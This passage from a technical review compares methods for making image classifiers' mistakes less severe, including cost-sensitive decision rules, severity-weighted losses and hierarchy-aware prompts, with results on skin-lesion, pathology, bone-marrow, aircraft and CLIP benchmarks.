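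On 1,512 pictures from ISIC 2018, the correction looks like a clear success at first. Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.5%, and mistakes between benign and malignant fell from 220 to 145. But the direction of those mistakes matters:

| Mistakes on ISIC 2018 | Ordinary network | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Wrong diagnosis within the right group | 94 | 105 |

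All of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, while missed cancers rose slightly. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total of mistakes between groups still falls, from 823 to 775. If it counts more than 26 times as much, the correction does harm. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but a system that people adopt for safety should not miss more cancers.

The results on SICAPv2, a set of prostate tissue images, were better. Missed cancers fell from 136 to 115 and false alarms from 55 to 52. The correction didn't take costs into account in either case, since its classifiers treat missed cancers and false alarms as the same kind of error. CRM with an unequal cost table would have targeted missed cancers directly, but Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates didn't test it.

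Their ordinary ResNet-50 missed 67 malignant lesions. In *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, the cross-entropy ResNet-50 missed about 120 and the specially trained one missed 56. If the two test sets are comparable, most of the apparent gain from special training could come from a weak baseline, as happened with HXE and soft labels on iNaturalist-19.

### Pathology slides: a gain from training

A pathologist may see several conditions on one tissue slide but records only the most urgent. *Every Error has Its Magnitude* (Hong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for this situation. The network receives each slide as thousands of small patches, but only the whole slide has a label.

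Their method has three parts. The first is a loss that multiplies cross-entropy by a severity weight, averaged over the network's predicted probabilities. Predicting a diagnosis three steps less urgent than the true one has a weight of 1.6 × 3 = 4.8, while correct predictions and overly cautious mistakes have a weight of 1. If the network splits its probability equally between the right diagnosis and one three steps less urgent, the weight is 2.9. (The printed formula reverses the two directions, presumably a notation error.) The second part makes predictions at different levels of the hierarchy agree, much as HAF does. The third creates new training examples by adding patches typical of a more urgent slide to a less urgent one and giving the mixture the more urgent label.

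Hong and colleagues tested the method on BRACS, a public set of breast tissue slides, and on their own colon biopsies. Both datasets have seven diagnoses. The severity score in the table is higher when mistakes are milder. Overrating a case by one step scores 100, and underrating it by one step scores 33.

| Training, with the TransMIL network | BRACS: accuracy | Severity score | Colon: accuracy | Severity score |
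|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40.2% | 50.2 | 90.4% | 44.2 |
| HXE, α = 0.1 | 44.1% | 49.2 | 90.8% | 50.7 |
| HAF | 44.8% | 47.5 | 91.2% | 49.7 |
| Cross-entropy + mixed slides | 45.6% | 53.2 | 91.3% | 55.9 |
| Full method | 47.6% | 55.7 | 92.3% | 56.2 |

The full method had the highest accuracy and the mildest mistakes on both data sets. But on the colon slides, training with ordinary cross-entropy and adding the mixed slides produced nearly all of the improvement in severity. Training on more mixed cases seems to have helped more there than accounting for how bad each mistake is.

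On BRACS, the evidence about the severity loss is mixed. Removing it lowered the full method's score to 47.1 with TransMIL but hardly changed the score with a second type of network (54.5 against 54.6). BRACS has only 87 test slides, and the full method's scores varied by 3 to 4 points between runs, so small differences mean little.

The gain comes entirely from training. None of the baselines uses a decision rule, so it is unknown how much an unequal cost table would have improved the plain network. *Every Error has Its Magnitude* acknowledges in its supplement that the loss needs the relations between all classes in advance, which is difficult when those relations are ambiguous or there are very many classes.

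In a side experiment similar to the shuffled trees, Hong and colleagues ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes in an arbitrary order of urgency, from birds (least urgent) to trucks (most urgent). Their loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.6%, but the mistakes became only slightly milder, with the severity score rising from 34.8 to 35.7. This may be because an arbitrary order gives the network little visual structure to learn.

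### Bone-marrow cells: a gain from both

Blood cells develop in several lineages and mature through a series of stages within each. Confusing two neighbouring stages is a much milder mistake than assigning a cell to the wrong lineage. Bozorgpour, Schüffler and colleagues (2026), in *HemaHier*, added a new output stage to DinoBloom, a network already trained on blood-cell images. In their main test they left DinoBloom's 21.6 million weights frozen and trained 5 million new ones.

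The output stage predicts the lineage and the cell type separately. It then multiplies the probability of each lineage by the probability of each cell type within that lineage, so the two predictions fit together. A further output estimates how mature the cell is. Bozorgpour and colleagues compared this with a flat classifier on the same frozen features, using five different splits of each data set:

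| Data set | Error: flat | HemaHier | Cells in the wrong lineage: flat | HemaHier | Share of mistakes: flat | HemaHier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKA1 | 27.9% | 26.0% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 36% | 37% |
| UKA2 | 11.6% | 10.5% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 31% | 30% |
| MLLv1 | 18.5% | 15.8% | 12.7% | 10.6% | 69% | 67% |

HemaHier puts fewer cells in the wrong lineage on all three data sets, mostly because it is more accurate. The share of mistakes that cross lineages barely changes, as shown in the last two columns, which are calculated from Bozorgpour and colleagues' averages. They describe HemaHier's mistakes as both fewer and milder, but these figures mainly support the claim that there are fewer.

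A change in decoding, the step that turns the outputs into an answer, gives better evidence for milder mistakes. On UKA2, a different way of combining the fine and lineage predictions further reduced both the number of wrong lineages and the average tree distance, without retraining the network. The macro-F1 score stayed practically the same, at 87.6% against 87.5%. The improvement over the flat classifier thus comes from training, and the new decoding reduces severity further. But the new decoder needs the lineage output that training provided, so it can't be applied to classifiers without one.

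Rare cells are harder for any decision rule to handle. *CytoDINO* (2025), another bone-marrow classifier, describes a data set with nearly 30,000 mature neutrophils but fewer than 50 examples of a cell type that indicates a dangerous leukaemia. A rule that heavily penalises missing that type helps only if the network gives the type a noticeable probability when it appears. *CytoDINO* changes the training instead, using a version of soft labels that spreads 95% of the softened probability over cell types in the same lineage.

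### Skin lesions and aircraft: a gain from training and architecture

*H²EDL* has a small classifier at every branching point of the tree, as the conditional softmax does, but each one produces an amount of evidence for every branch. For three branches with evidence of 6, 0 and 0, the classifier adds 1 to each number and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11. With no evidence, each branch would get one third. The network can therefore produce strong evidence that an aircraft is a Boeing 737 but little evidence for any particular variant.

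The network kept more of its aircraft mistakes within the right manufacturer and showed the same tendency, less strongly, on DERM12345, a skin-lesion dataset with 40 diagnoses in a four-level tree. It answers with its most probable class and uses no cost table, so the gain comes from the architecture and the loss together. Its mistakes were compared only with those of a flat network, not with those of the same tree with an ordinary softmax at each branch, so the benefit of the evidence itself remains unclear.

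Between 70% and 74% of the diagnostic mistakes began with the first decision, a choice among four broad groups. When the researchers supplied the right group, accuracy on the exact diagnosis rose from about 57% to 79%. Improving this first choice could make a large difference, whereas better distinctions further down the tree would help much less.

H²EDL could work well with CRM because its probabilities are more reliable. Its calibration error was 16.4% on skin lesions, against 31.4% for flat cross-entropy, and 8.8% against 19.5% on aircraft. Doubling the training time on aircraft widened the gap to 8.6% against 24.1%. Temperature scaling might reduce that gap with almost no extra computation, but it was not among the baselines.

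The method can also learn from incomplete diagnoses. When three quarters of the skin pictures had only a broad label, it reached 51.2% accuracy on exact diagnoses, compared with 37.6% for a flat network that spread each broad label evenly over the possible diagnoses. Discarding the pictures with only a broad label gave 52.0%, so the broad labels did not improve exact diagnoses, although they helped the network choose the right broad group.

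### CLIP: changing the descriptions

Retraining is least attractive for large general-purpose models, which may be expensive to train or available only through a company's servers. CLIP, the best-known such model for connecting images and text, turns a picture and a description of each class into vectors, then picks the class whose vector is most similar to the picture's. In this approach, called zero-shot classification, a user can define new classes by writing descriptions, without any training pictures.

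*Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) uses a language model to write class descriptions that take the label tree into account, then gives them to CLIP. The paper reports less severe mistakes, measured by the distance in the tree between the predicted and correct classes.

The method falls between training-time methods and post-hoc decision rules. It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, but the descriptions act as the weight vectors of a last layer, so new descriptions change the probabilities and not just the rule applied to them. These vectors resemble the fixed targets of Barz and Denzler, except that they come from text. Unlike CRM, the method can also distinguish pictures that the old descriptions scored identically.

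CRM could run on top of CLIP, because a softmax turns CLIP's similarities into probabilities, but the result depends on the scale of the similarities. If the model multiplies them by 100 before the softmax, a difference of 0.01 makes one class 2.7 times as probable as another. At a scale of 50, the factor is only 1.6. An engineer would therefore need some labelled validation pictures to choose the scale before trusting the expected costs, even though the model needs no training pictures.

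### Language models that return only a label

There seem to be no direct tests of these methods on language models used as classifiers. CRM needs class probabilities, which a model that just replies "rose" doesn't provide. One workaround is to ask the same question many times and use each answer's share of the replies as its probability. If 20 replies contain 8 roses, 1 sunflower, 7 buses and 4 cars, the shares match the running example and CRM answers "bus".

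Twenty replies are too few to make that answer reliable. The expected costs of "rose" and "bus" differ by only 0.05, while the random error in that difference is about 0.40 if the replies are independent. Reducing the error to the size of the difference would take about 1,300 replies. The choice matters little, though, when the expected costs are this close.

Sampling works much better when costs are very unequal. In the melanoma example, two "melanoma" replies out of 20 exceed the threshold of 1/11. If the model gives that answer 40% of the time, the chance of fewer than two such replies is about 1 in 2,000.

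Repeated sampling measures how often the model gives each answer, not how often that answer is right. If a model always labels a certain kind of melanoma "benign", all 20 of 20 samples will be "benign", and no cost table can change the result. Detecting this error requires labelled test cases, and correcting it requires better information about the image, from further training or a second model.
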